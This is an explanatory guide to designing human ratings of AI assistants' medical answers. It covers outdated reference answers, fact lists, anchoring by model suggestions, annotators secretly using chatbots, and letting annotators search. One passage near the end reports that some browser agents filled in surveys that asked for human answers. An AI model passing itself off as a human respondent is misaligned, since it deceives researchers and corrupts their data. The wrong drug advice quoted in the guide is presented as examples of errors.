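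A team could save money by having a model write the references, but somebody would still have to check them. MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, came with reference answers from GPT-4 for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked 40 of these answers by hand and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (-1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign while using the right formula, got 0 and concluded that there was no triangle. Current models are much less likely to make this mistake, but a reference answer about medicines can contain errors that are harder to spot.

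### How a wrong reference changes ratings

Suppose the medicines team reuses questions and answers that a US hospital pharmacy wrote in 2022. One question is "Do I need a prescription to buy naloxone nasal spray?" (naloxone reverses opioid overdoses). The reference answer is "yes", which was right until 2023, when the US drug regulator approved a naloxone spray for sale without a prescription.

Assistant A's output states that no prescription is needed, and B's states that one is. An annotator without medical training compares both outputs with the reference, sees that A's contradicts it, and gives A a 1 and B a 5. A pharmacist who knew the current rules would have given A the 5 and B the 1. On this prompt, the outdated reference turns a four-point lead for A into a four-point lead for B. If the same thing happened on one prompt in twenty, the gap between the assistants' average scores would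 move by 0.4 points, enough to reverse A's 0.3-point lead in the pilot described earlier.

This error systematically favours B, the assistant whose knowledge is less up to date, so hiring more annotators wouldn't help.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular sets of factual questions for outdated reference answers. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and used an automated search to find the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions were out of date. One set still gave China as the most populous country, although India now has more people.

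They then tested eight models and counted the answers that were correct at the time of the test but wrong according to the reference. These made up between 8% and 24% of a model's answers to the time-sensitive questions. On one question set, the share was 24% for GPT-4o-mini and less than 10% for a small Llama model, so the outdated references would have distorted a comparison between the two. The search tool also made mistakes, since its answers matched the evidence it had found only about 90% of the time, and the percentages leave out questions with stable answers. But prescription rules, approvals and safety warnings do change, so the medicines team should expect some of its reference answers to become outdated.

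A reference can also mislead by being incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), automated graders marked 624 answers to factual questions as right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. They marked 66 correct answers wrong, mostly because the references were incomplete, and only 5 wrong answers right. If human annotators' errors follow a similar pattern, a team can usually trust a match with the reference but should recheck outputs that don't match.

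Automated graders also rely on reference answers, sometimes too heavily. Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o grade other models' answers to questions that it had itself answered wrongly. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.21 with no reference, 0.24 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.67 with a reference written by a person. The annotators had seen the same human-written reference, so some of the improvement may come from both using the same reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told graders to mark answers strictly by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o marked 98.5% of answers as instructed when the references were correct, but only 49.8% when they were randomly chosen wrong ones, often because it relied on its own knowledge and rejected answers that matched the wrong reference.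 GPT-5's share fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, which also means that it would pass on almost every mistake in a team's references.

### Turning a reference into a list of facts

An annotator who compares a whole output with a whole reference must decide how much each difference matters. Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of summary rating methods appeared in the previous section, reduced this problem by breaking each reference summary into separate facts, which they call atomic content units. Their method has four steps.

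1. **Write the list.** For each sentence of the reference, a writer notes the main statement and then adds every other fact as a separate item, with just enough context to make sense. One reference begins "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty for David Ospina's clash with Oscar." The writer turned this into "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty" and "David Ospina clashed with Oscar", and added other items from the rest of the summary, such as "Oscar is Brazilian".
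2. **Match the facts.** An annotator reads an output and marks each fact as present or absent. The reference stays on the screen to explain what the items mean.
3. **Calculate the score.** The score is a measure of recall, the share of the listed facts that the output contains.
4. **Adjust for length.** A long output has more chances to include the listed facts, so outputs longer than the reference lose part of their score.

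The last two steps use these formulas:

score = facts found ÷ facts on the list

adjusted score = score × e^((1 − length ratio) ÷ k)

The length ratio is the number of words in the output divided by the number in the reference. The adjustment applies only when this ratio is above 1, and a smaller k lowers the score more. Liu and colleagues chose k so that adjusted scores no longer rose with length, setting it to 2 for their main set of news articles. For example, a 70-word summary that contains 4 of the 10 facts from a 55-word reference scores 0.40 before adjustment. Its length ratio is 1.27, so the adjustment multiplies the score by about 0.87, which leaves 0.35.

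The adjustment can change which system scores higher. GSum included 44.5% of the listed facts and BRIO 44.0%, but GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and BRIO's 70. After the adjustment, BRIO scored 37.2 and GSum 34.9. The medicines team should probably leave the adjustment out, because it would lower an assistant's score for adding a useful warning. If patients find long answers hard to use, the team can measure length separately, as Liu and colleagues recommend for summaries.

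The main advantage of a list is the high agreement mentioned earlier, an alpha of about 0.75 against 0.22 to 0.35 for ratings of whole summaries. This isn't surprising, since it is easier to decide whether a summary mentions a penalty than how good the summary is. But some of the disagreement moves to an earlier stage, when someone decides what goes on the list. In early tests, Liu and colleagues had several people write lists for the same references and found that the choice of list made little difference to how well annotators agreed. That is reassuring, but two lists could produce equally good agreement and still give the same system different scores.

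Writing a list took two to five minutes per summary, and the whole project took about 150 hours. At first the writers proofread one another's lists until they agreed. After that, one person wrote the list for each reference. A team has to write each list only once, however many outputs it later tests.

The disadvantage is that a summary gets no credit for good content that the reference lacks. Of the nine facts listed from the football reference, BRIO's summary contained seven and GPT-3's only three. GPT-3's summary instead reported that Oscar might have a concussion and that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty, perhaps even a red card. None of this was on the list, yet annotators who read the article preferred GPT-3's summary, by 4.00 to 3.33. The list also gives every item equal weight, so Oscar's nationality counts for as much as the missing penalty.

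A list like this has a more serious flaw for the medicines team, because an output can contain every listed fact and still be dangerous. An output that covered everything in the pharmacist's answer about warfarin and ibuprofen would get full marks even if it also gave the dangerous naproxen advice described earlier.

Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a prototype that deals with both problems. An expert sorts the facts for each question into three groups, which for the warfarin question might look like this:

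- **Must have:** Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor who knows you take warfarin has told you to.
- **Should have:** Ask a doctor or pharmacist which painkiller is suitable.
- **Avoid:** Any claim that naproxen or a similar anti-inflammatory is a safe alternative.

The expert can also take items from the systems' outputs, so a good point doesn't have to appear in a reference to count. An expert who prefers one assistant might fill the list with points that it makes, so Dietz removes the systems' names and shows the outputs in random order. Dietz argues for this design but doesn't test whether it produces better scores. A team that used it would have to update the list when a later assistant made a good new point, and then check the earlier outputs against the new item.

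### Which safeguards are worth paying for

Some ways of protecting a study against bad references have evidence behind them, while others are only sensible.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authors | One person's slips, or a bias towards one assistant | Some indirect evidence |
| Several references per prompt | Good answers that one author didn't think of | Tests with automated graders |
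| A source and date for each reference | Outdated answers | Good sense |
| A way to dispute the reference | Mistakes that annotators notice | Good sense |
| Blind rating of the reference | References that are worse than the outputs | Several studies have exposed weak references this way |
| A first rating before the reference appears | Ratings that the reference has changed | Good sense |

Independence matters most when a model helps to write the references. In the 2026 WMT campaign, ten language pairs had no human reference. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate the documents for these and six other pairs, then used automatic quality scores to choose which translations would serve as references. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the chosen translations. When the researchers scored the systems against these references, GPT-5.5 came first on chrF, an automatic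 measure of how many short runs of characters two texts share, but human annotators ranked it eighth.

The machine-made references still worked well overall. On the documents that also had a human translation, the system rankings they produced had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from human ratings, compared with 0.82 for the human references. Misplacing one system does little damage in a campaign that ranks 30, but the medicines team has only two assistants, so the same error would give it the wrong answer. It shouldn't let either assistant, or a closely related model, write the references.

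A second human expert is expensive. Krumdick and colleagues also had experts write a new set of business and finance questions with reference answers, and had each answer checked at least twice. Each question took about an hour to create. At that pace, 40 prompts from a pharmacist who charges $60 an hour would cost the medicines team $2,400, about a third of its budget. Simple questions should take less time. The team could also use the second pharmacist only for prompts where a mistake could hurt someone, and ask that pharmacist to write an answer before reading the first one, because someone who only proofreads may accept a plausible mistake.

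If both pharmacists' answers are good, the team can keep both as references and, as in *CLEV*, accept an output that agrees with either. Having several references helped the automated graders in most of the tests described earlier, but those results don't show how human annotators would use them. Extra references also don't correct a mistake that their writers share, as when two pharmacists consult the same old handbook and both say that naloxone needs a prescription.

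Recording each answer's source and date takes almost no effort. A team that saw "2022" beside the naloxone answer would have had a reason to check it again. Records also help explain strange results. Kanojia and colleagues noted which model had written each of their references, so they could connect GPT-5.5's suspiciously high score with the share of references it had written.

Annotators also need permission to disagree with the reference. Under the guidelines in *CLEV*, they should note difficult cases for discussion but base the rating mainly on the reference. An annotator who knew about the 2023 change would probably still have to mark A's naloxone answer as wrong. It would be better to let the annotator flag the prompt and leave the output unrated until a pharmacist has checked the reference. If the pharmacist changes it, annotators should rate both assistants' outputs again. Correcting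 only the ratings someone complained about would restore A's points but leave B with points it shouldn't have.

Blind rating is the safeguard with the best record. The team mixes some of its reference answers with the outputs, removes all labels and has annotators rate everything in the same way. Kanojia and colleagues used such ratings and found that their references varied in quality. Translations chosen from a leading general-purpose model scored within 2 points out of 100 of the strongest systems, while those from a smaller specialised model scored 14 to 17 points lower. The automatic quality scores had not shown this difference. An early version of the method had also chosen about 150 documents in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, and a basic language check detected the error.

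Blind rating works only if the annotators can judge an answer without a reference, so the medicines team would need pharmacists for this part. Rating the reference alongside two outputs means 50% more ratings per prompt, so it makes sense to do this for a sample of prompts. Blind rating has exposed weak references, but the studies that used it don't show how much replacing those references would improve a comparison between systems.

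The team could also ask annotators for a rating first, then show them the reference and let them revise the rating. Dietz similarly argues that experts should form an opinion before seeing a machine's suggestion, because people tend to accept an answer they are shown. By recording both ratings, the team can see which outputs gained or lost points because of the reference. But this takes longer, some annotators may be reluctant to change a rating they have just given, and a first rating from someone without medical training may be little more than a guess.

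With $7,000, the medicines team should start with sources, dates and a way to dispute the reference. These cost very little and together could have caught the naloxone mistake. The team could then pay a pharmacist to rate perhaps 15 reference answers blind, mixed with outputs from A and B. If the references score clearly higher than the outputs, annotators without medical training can use them with some confidence. If they don't, the team would do better to pay pharmacists to rate the outputs directly.

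## Machine suggestions, error checklists and other cues shown to annotators

Like a reference answer, a language model's suggested score can anchor an annotator's rating. So can the model's explanation of why an answer is right, a checklist of errors, or an example with a number attached.

Suppose assistant B tells a patient they can drink grapefruit juice while taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, as long as the two are a few hours apart. This is wrong, because the juice's effect on how the body breaks down simvastatin lasts a day or more. An annotator without medical training might give the answer a 3. If the screen showed "Suggested rating: 5" from a language model, the same annotator might give it a 5.

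If the model had suggested a 1, following it would have made the rating more accurate. So researchers can't tell whether a cue helped just from seeing ratings move towards it. They also need to know the right answers, and some of the experiments below had none to check against.

### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of suggested labels in a preregistered experiment. Its 410 annotators chose the themes that applied to excerpts from recorded community conversations, making over 7,000 annotations in total. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccines, with 20 possible labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five annotators labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

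One group of annotators worked unaided. Three others saw labels from GPT-4. The first saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them as options already highlighted on the form.

The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, while those who saw suggestions took between 66 and 79. The aided groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra time. They felt more confident about their work. Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by a majority of the unaided annotators, compared with between 81% and 87% in the aided groups. Telling annotators that the list came from AI made little difference.

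This changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw the plain list applied it to 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would think far more people had weighed the evidence before getting vaccinated. Identifying themes takes interpretation, so the experiment can't show which set is better.

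### How a model can end up marking its own work

Schroeder and colleagues then treated each set of human labels as the answer key and scored GPT-4 against it. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels in the key or adds others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions as a plain list, although its labels were the same in both calculations. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions.

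The second score is circular. The model proposes labels, annotators adopt many of them, and the researchers then treat the annotators' labels as correct and find that the model matches them well. Every mistake that the annotators adopted raises the model's score.

The medicines team could easily run into this problem if it wanted to know whether a model could replace its annotators. Suppose the model and unaided annotators give the same rating to 50 of 100 outputs. The team then shows annotators the model's ratings, and they change their own to match on 30 of the other 50. Agreement rises to 80% whether those 30 suggestions were right or wrong, even though the model hasn't improved.

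Taking the suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem, because models tend to give similar labels. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against the unaided annotators' labels. If GPT-4's suggestions move annotators' labels closer to GPT-4's, Llama's score against those annotators will probably rise too.

### Suggested grades

Annotators still seem to follow suggestions when they grade on a short scale, which leaves less room for interpretation than a list of themes. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 45 systems, with citations to source passages. Annotators judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. They worked from scratch on some topics, while on others they saw GPT-4o's grade and could correct it.

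| | Judging from scratch | Correcting GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Annotator and GPT-4o gave the same grade | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o: partial support; annotator: none | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o: full support; annotator: none | 5.9% | 6.3% |

Annotators found no support where GPT-4o's label was full support about as often as before. Most of the increase in agreement came from milder disagreements, where anchoring would be easiest. But the two columns cover different topics, so some of the increase may be because the 14 topics were easier to judge.

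Agreement on individual grades also didn't carry over to the ranking of systems. The researchers scored each system by the share of its citations that supported their sentences, once using the annotators' grades and once using GPT-4o's. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.88 for judging from scratch and 0.79 for correcting. The drop may be due to noise, since the scores for correcting were based on 14 topics rather than 22.

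The higher agreement could still reflect better judgement if GPT-4o's suggested grades helped annotators notice things they would otherwise have missed. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to recheck 537 cases in which the annotator and GPT-4o disagreed. When the annotator had graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the annotator 31%. When the annotator had corrected GPT-4o's grade, the figures were 52% and 37%. Annotators had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a long passage, and a suggested grade might have made them look again.

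However, the recheck included only disagreements. When an annotator accepted a wrong grade from GPT-4o, the two agreed, so nobody rechecked the case. Suggestions are likely to cause this kind of error, and a team can find it only by rechecking some of the agreements as well.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked carbon dioxide figures, presented as an AI's suggestions, against tables from company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

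Given the result about extra work, the medicines team should ask annotators to explain either every rating or none. If they had to explain a rating only when it differed from the model's, agreeing would save them work.

### Explanations

Explanations should make annotators less dependent on a model's verdict, because they give annotators something to check. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowd workers in five groups of 16. Each worker judged 20 claims, half true, from a collection that people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote its explanations from the same ten Wikipedia passages that some groups saw, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

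| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On average, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time, about the same as the 73% for people who read the passages, and they needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen neither, and worse than chance. Many said that the explanation sounded convincing, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

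Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides removed most of the harm but also much of the benefit. Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43% where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but with 16 people per group, that difference could be due to chance.

Current models are wrong much less often than GPT-3.5, so their explanations should now help people more on average. That average matters less in an evaluation, which is meant to find the mistakes assistants still make. If the explaining model makes the same error about grapefruit juice as assistant B, its fluent explanation will give annotators a reason to overlook the error.

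A model's answer can also mislead people when it expresses uncertainty. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT's fact checks correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. They called 4 true headlines false and were unsure about the rest. Among people asked whether they believed the headlines, the fact checks lowered belief in true headlines called false by 12.8 percentage points and raised belief in false headlines rated unsure by 9.1 points. The second result is tentative because it rests on only two headlines, but people may treat an unsure verdict as weak support.

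Fact checks written by people made participants much better at telling true headlines from false ones. Most of that gain was on true headlines, where ChatGPT had done badly, so the human fact checks may have worked better because they were more informative rather than because people wrote them.

DeVerna and colleagues also let some participants decide whether to open each of ChatGPT's fact checks. About half of these participants opened nearly all 40, and the rest opened seven or eight on average. A team that adds an optional "show suggestion" button would therefore have some annotators rating nearly every item with the model's help and others rating most items without it.

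### Error checklists

An error checklist directs annotators' attention to particular faults. In the study by Hosking and colleagues described earlier, annotators who checked for errors before rating quality gave the model MPT their highest average score, 3.77, compared with 3.66 for the model Falcon. Those who only rated quality narrowly preferred Falcon, by 3.79 to 3.76. Annotators had marked irrelevant content in 7% of Falcon's outputs and 2% of MPT's, so the checklist may have made people give more weight to faults like this. The gaps are small enough that chance could also explain the reversal.

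Hosking and colleagues take a different result as proof that the checklist primed annotators. Quality ratings followed the marked errors more closely when the same people had done both. But one person's error marks and quality ratings would match fairly well even without priming, because both reflect that person's tastes and mistakes. The correlations can't separate this from an effect of the checklist.

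Priming might suit the medicines team. If the checklist covers wrong doses and missing warnings, annotators will probably base their ratings more on correctness and less on style. Priming would be a problem if the team wanted to know which answers patients prefer without being told what to look for.

Still, a checklist can't give annotators knowledge they lack. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either confidently or cautiously, then compared the errors crowd workers marked with those the researchers marked themselves on a smaller sample.

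| Style of output | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the confident outputs, which had the most errors according to the researchers. If assistant B is wrong more often than assistant A but sounds more confident, a checkbox labelled "factually incorrect" could make B look more accurate.

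### Numbers attached to examples

Some studies show annotators an example with a score so that they all interpret the numbers the same way. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) tested whether this anchors ratings. Seventy-seven crowd workers rated replies from three simple chatbots for readability and for coherence, meaning how well a reply fitted the conversation. They could use any numbers they liked, but some saw a standard human reply with a score of 100 for both qualities.

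The example raised ratings towards 100. When annotators rated both qualities on one screen, the average rating was 73 with the example and 59 without it. When they rated each quality on a separate screen, the averages were 69 and 61.

The example also made annotators more consistent with one another in three of four comparisons. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when different annotators rate the same outputs similarly.

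| Screen | Quality | Consistency without the example | Consistency with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualities together | Readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Both qualities together | Coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| One quality at a time | Readability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| One quality at a time | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Santhanam and colleagues suggest that anchoring may have produced the extra consistency. Annotators who lean on the same number will agree more, even if none of them reads any more carefully. A more favourable explanation is that the example gave annotators a shared sense of the scale, which had no limits, so one person's "good" might otherwise be 10 and another's 500. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also can't separate the effect of the number from that of the human reply, because annotators always saw the two together.

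The medicines team already uses a scale from 1 to 5, so it has less need to show a number beside every output. It could instead show annotators one example of each rating in the training session, which would explain the whole scale without pushing their ratings upwards.

### Annotators who use chatbots without saying so

Even if a team removes every suggestion from the annotation interface, annotators can still consult a chatbot in another tab, which can influence their ratings. If that chatbot is one of the systems being evaluated, its answers can affect the ratings of its own outputs without the team's knowledge.

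In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. That task is unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often annotators use one when they only have to click on a rating.

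Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and also took part in studies on Prolific, a popular platform for recruiting research participants. They matched the times of chats and studies and found that ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of 712,930 submissions. Choosing regular ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate, while leaving out histories from other chatbots, which three quarters of the participants also used, lowered it.

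People varied widely around this average. Of the 408, 21 made 64% of the assisted submissions. A study with thousands of participants can tolerate a few people like that, but if the medicines team hires six annotators and one of them relies on a chatbot, a sixth of its ratings are suspect.

The choice of platform matters as well. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a comparison of 13 companies. A detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, but around 16% of 400 responses from the other. Prolific paid for that study and built the detector, so the comparison isn't a neutral guide to which company to use.

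Detecting chatbot use is harder in a rating study than in a survey with written answers. Xu and Malkin flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. An annotator who asks a chatbot about an output and then selects a rating of 4 pastes nothing into the form. Yet about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, choices or exact answers.

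*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect annotators who copy a chatbot's ratings. The team has a chatbot rate the same outputs, then tests whether an annotator's ratings help predict other annotators' ratings better than the chatbot's ratings do alone. An honest annotator's ratings should improve the prediction, while ratings copied from the chatbot do not. The method needs several annotators per output, and a poor result is better treated as a reason to look closer than as proof of cheating.

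Telling annotators not to use chatbots takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it works is weak. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them as having used it, compared with 4 of the 50 who weren't asked. That difference could easily be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a language model. Another 29.4%, possibly including some of the same people, gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

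Asking for human answers did have a clear effect on browser agents, programs that can fill in a web form on their own. In tests in February 2026, Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed 21 of the ordinary surveys and 7 of the others. Gemini's agent refused every survey.

People have less reason to comply because breaking the rule rarely has consequences for them. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed that someone had used ChatGPT despite a ban in 60 cases where the researchers had decided whether to pay, and the researchers paid in all 60.

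### Choosing what to show

The safest screen for the medicines team shows the prompt, the output, the scale and the same short checklist for both assistants. It doesn't name the assistants or include machine suggestions. The team should also tell annotators not to use chatbots, and should recruit a few people it can train and talk to, rather than an anonymous crowd.

A model's suggestions could still help catch errors that annotators miss. If the team uses them, annotators should rate the outputs before seeing the suggestions, and the team should keep both the original ratings and any revisions, as with reference answers. It is better to show the suggestions only after an annotator has finished all the outputs, because someone who sees them for the first ten answers may start to imitate them on the eleventh. The team then compares A and B using the original ratings, and asks a pharmacist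 to read the outputs where the model's and annotator's ratings differed widely. None of the experiments above tested this order, but it preserves ratings that the model hasn't influenced, which the team can't get once annotators have seen its suggestions.

If the team shows suggestions during rating, it needs a control group that rates without them, as in the pilot of reference answers. Assigning annotators at random and giving both groups the same outputs avoids the uncertainty that different topics caused in the comparison by Thakur and colleagues. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 points with suggestions and 0.1 without. The suggestions may be biased towards A, or they may be exposing real errors in B's answers. A pharmacist can find out which by reading a sample of the outputs, including some where annotators accepted the suggestion.

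The team should never score a model against labels that the model itself suggested, and should be wary of scoring a closely related model against them. If annotators saw the model's suggestion beside every output, the team will need to collect new ratings made without suggestions before it can measure how well that model grades.

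## Letting annotators look things up

A screen without suggestions keeps a model from influencing ratings, but it doesn't give annotators knowledge they lack. Suppose one of the medicines team's prompts is "Can I take St John's wort while I'm on the pill?" (St John's wort is a herbal remedy for low mood.) Assistant B answers that the herb is natural and won't affect the pill. But it speeds up the breakdown of the pill's hormones and can lead to an unplanned pregnancy. An annotator who doesn't know this might give B's answer a 4, but would probably give it a 1 after two minutes on a health service's website.

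Researchers call rating closed-book when annotators can't use outside sources and open-book when they can. Open-book rating can mean any of three arrangements, which measure different things.

| Access | What the annotator can use | What the rating measures |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book | The prompt, the output and their own knowledge | How correct the output seems to this annotator |
| Fixed packet | Documents or passages the team chose in advance | Whether those sources support the output |
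| Restricted search | A search tool that covers only approved sites | Correctness, as far as the annotator can establish it from those sites |
| Open web | Any page they can find | Correctness, as far as the annotator can establish it at all |

If the packet for the St John's wort question contained only a page on what time of day to take the pill, a careful annotator would have to say it doesn't settle the question, however wrong B's answer is. The rheumatology guideline described earlier had the opposite problem, since it supported an answer that was no longer true. A reference answer is in effect a one-page packet, so it has the same weakness. Letting annotators search gets closer to what the team wants to know, but the rating then also depends on how well they search and what the search engine returns that day.

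### Does searching help people notice a model's errors?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, ran the experiment closest to the medicines team's situation. For each of 54 general questions, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum, they had language models write an accurate answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. In the gum example, the minor error was that gum often blocks the intestines, and the major error was that it wraps itself around your organs and tickles you until you want to tell jokes.

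The researchers randomly assigned 560 adults in the United States to three groups. Each person rated nine answers, three of each kind, for accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The first group saw only the question and the answer. The second also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for the question. The third searched Google themselves, starting from a suggested query they could change.

| Type of answer | No search results | Three fixed results | Own search |
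|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers about as much as their own searches did. However, only people who searched for themselves rated accurate answers higher.

For a team comparing two assistants, the most useful figure is the rating gap between accurate answers and answers with minor errors, since current assistants rarely make absurd claims. That gap was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 when people ran their own searches. Suppose 10% of A's outputs and 30% of B's contain a minor error, and the rest are accurate. Annotators who rated like the people in this experiment would put A ahead by only 0.06 points without search results and by 0.15 if they ran their own searches. The larger difference is still small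 but easier to detect.

Even with search results, annotators rated answers with minor errors at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Some may have missed the error, while others may have reasonably decided that one mistake in an otherwise accurate paragraph deserves a 3 or a 4.

Searching for themselves also made people more confident, but it didn't always make them better judges. When answers contained major errors, people who searched rated their confidence at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.68 for those who saw fixed results, although the two groups rated the answers almost identically. The medicines team's most confident annotators may therefore not be its most accurate.

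The experiment probably made searching look easier than it often is. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which many websites have already corrected. The search results included a correct answer about 91% of the time, whether people searched or saw the fixed results. The models also wrote the errors on request, and errors that models make unprompted may be harder to spot.

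### How much of the source to supply

If a fixed packet can work as well as searching, the team has to decide what to put in it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check 15 details that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the detail in a keyword search, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the detail.

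| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Wrong details caught | Right details rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | about 40% | about 2% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from each group's average accuracy and how often people accepted a detail. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between these aids. The three groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, but by these estimates, people who read the model's explanation caught far fewer errors. Someone who accepted every detail without reading anything would have scored about 70%, because most of the details were right.

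People who saw three paragraphs rejected more of the correct details, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain what they needed. Having the full article mattered most for details that drew on several parts of it, such as a list of threats to an animal. On these, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also more accurate than those with the three paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. For simple facts such as a location, the type of help made no clear difference.

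A short extract may therefore be enough to check a painkiller's maximum dose, but annotators need a fuller source to check an output that discusses several interactions together. These participants judged only whether the article supported a detail, not whether the article was right.

### Conflicting results from research on news

Most research on searching and judgement concerns news, and its results conflict.

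In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) found that research improved crowd workers' judgments. The workers rated how misleading 368 articles were on a scale from 1 to 7. One group only opened the article. A second group also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found, and a third read up to four of the second group's links. The researchers collected 54 ratings per article from each group and compared them with the ratings of four journalists.

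A single worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with a journalist's when the worker did no research, and 0.52 with either kind of research. Research made a much larger difference when workers' ratings were averaged. About eight workers who did no research could predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, but even 54 of them couldn't match two journalists, because extra ratings can't correct a mistake that most people make when they have only the article. Among workers who searched for themselves, four were enough to match one journalist and 16 to match three.

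Some of this benefit may have arisen because the people who qualified for the search task were more diligent. The task was harder, and only 622 of the 2,185 people assigned to it qualified, compared with 623 of 1,530 in the group that did no research. The journalists had also searched for evidence using the same form, which may have brought their ratings closer to those of the workers who searched.

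More worryingly, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that searching can make people more likely to believe misinformation. In five studies, they asked Americans to judge popular news articles and compared the answers with professional fact-checkers' verdicts. The table shows how much searching changed, in percentage points, the share of people who rated an article as true.

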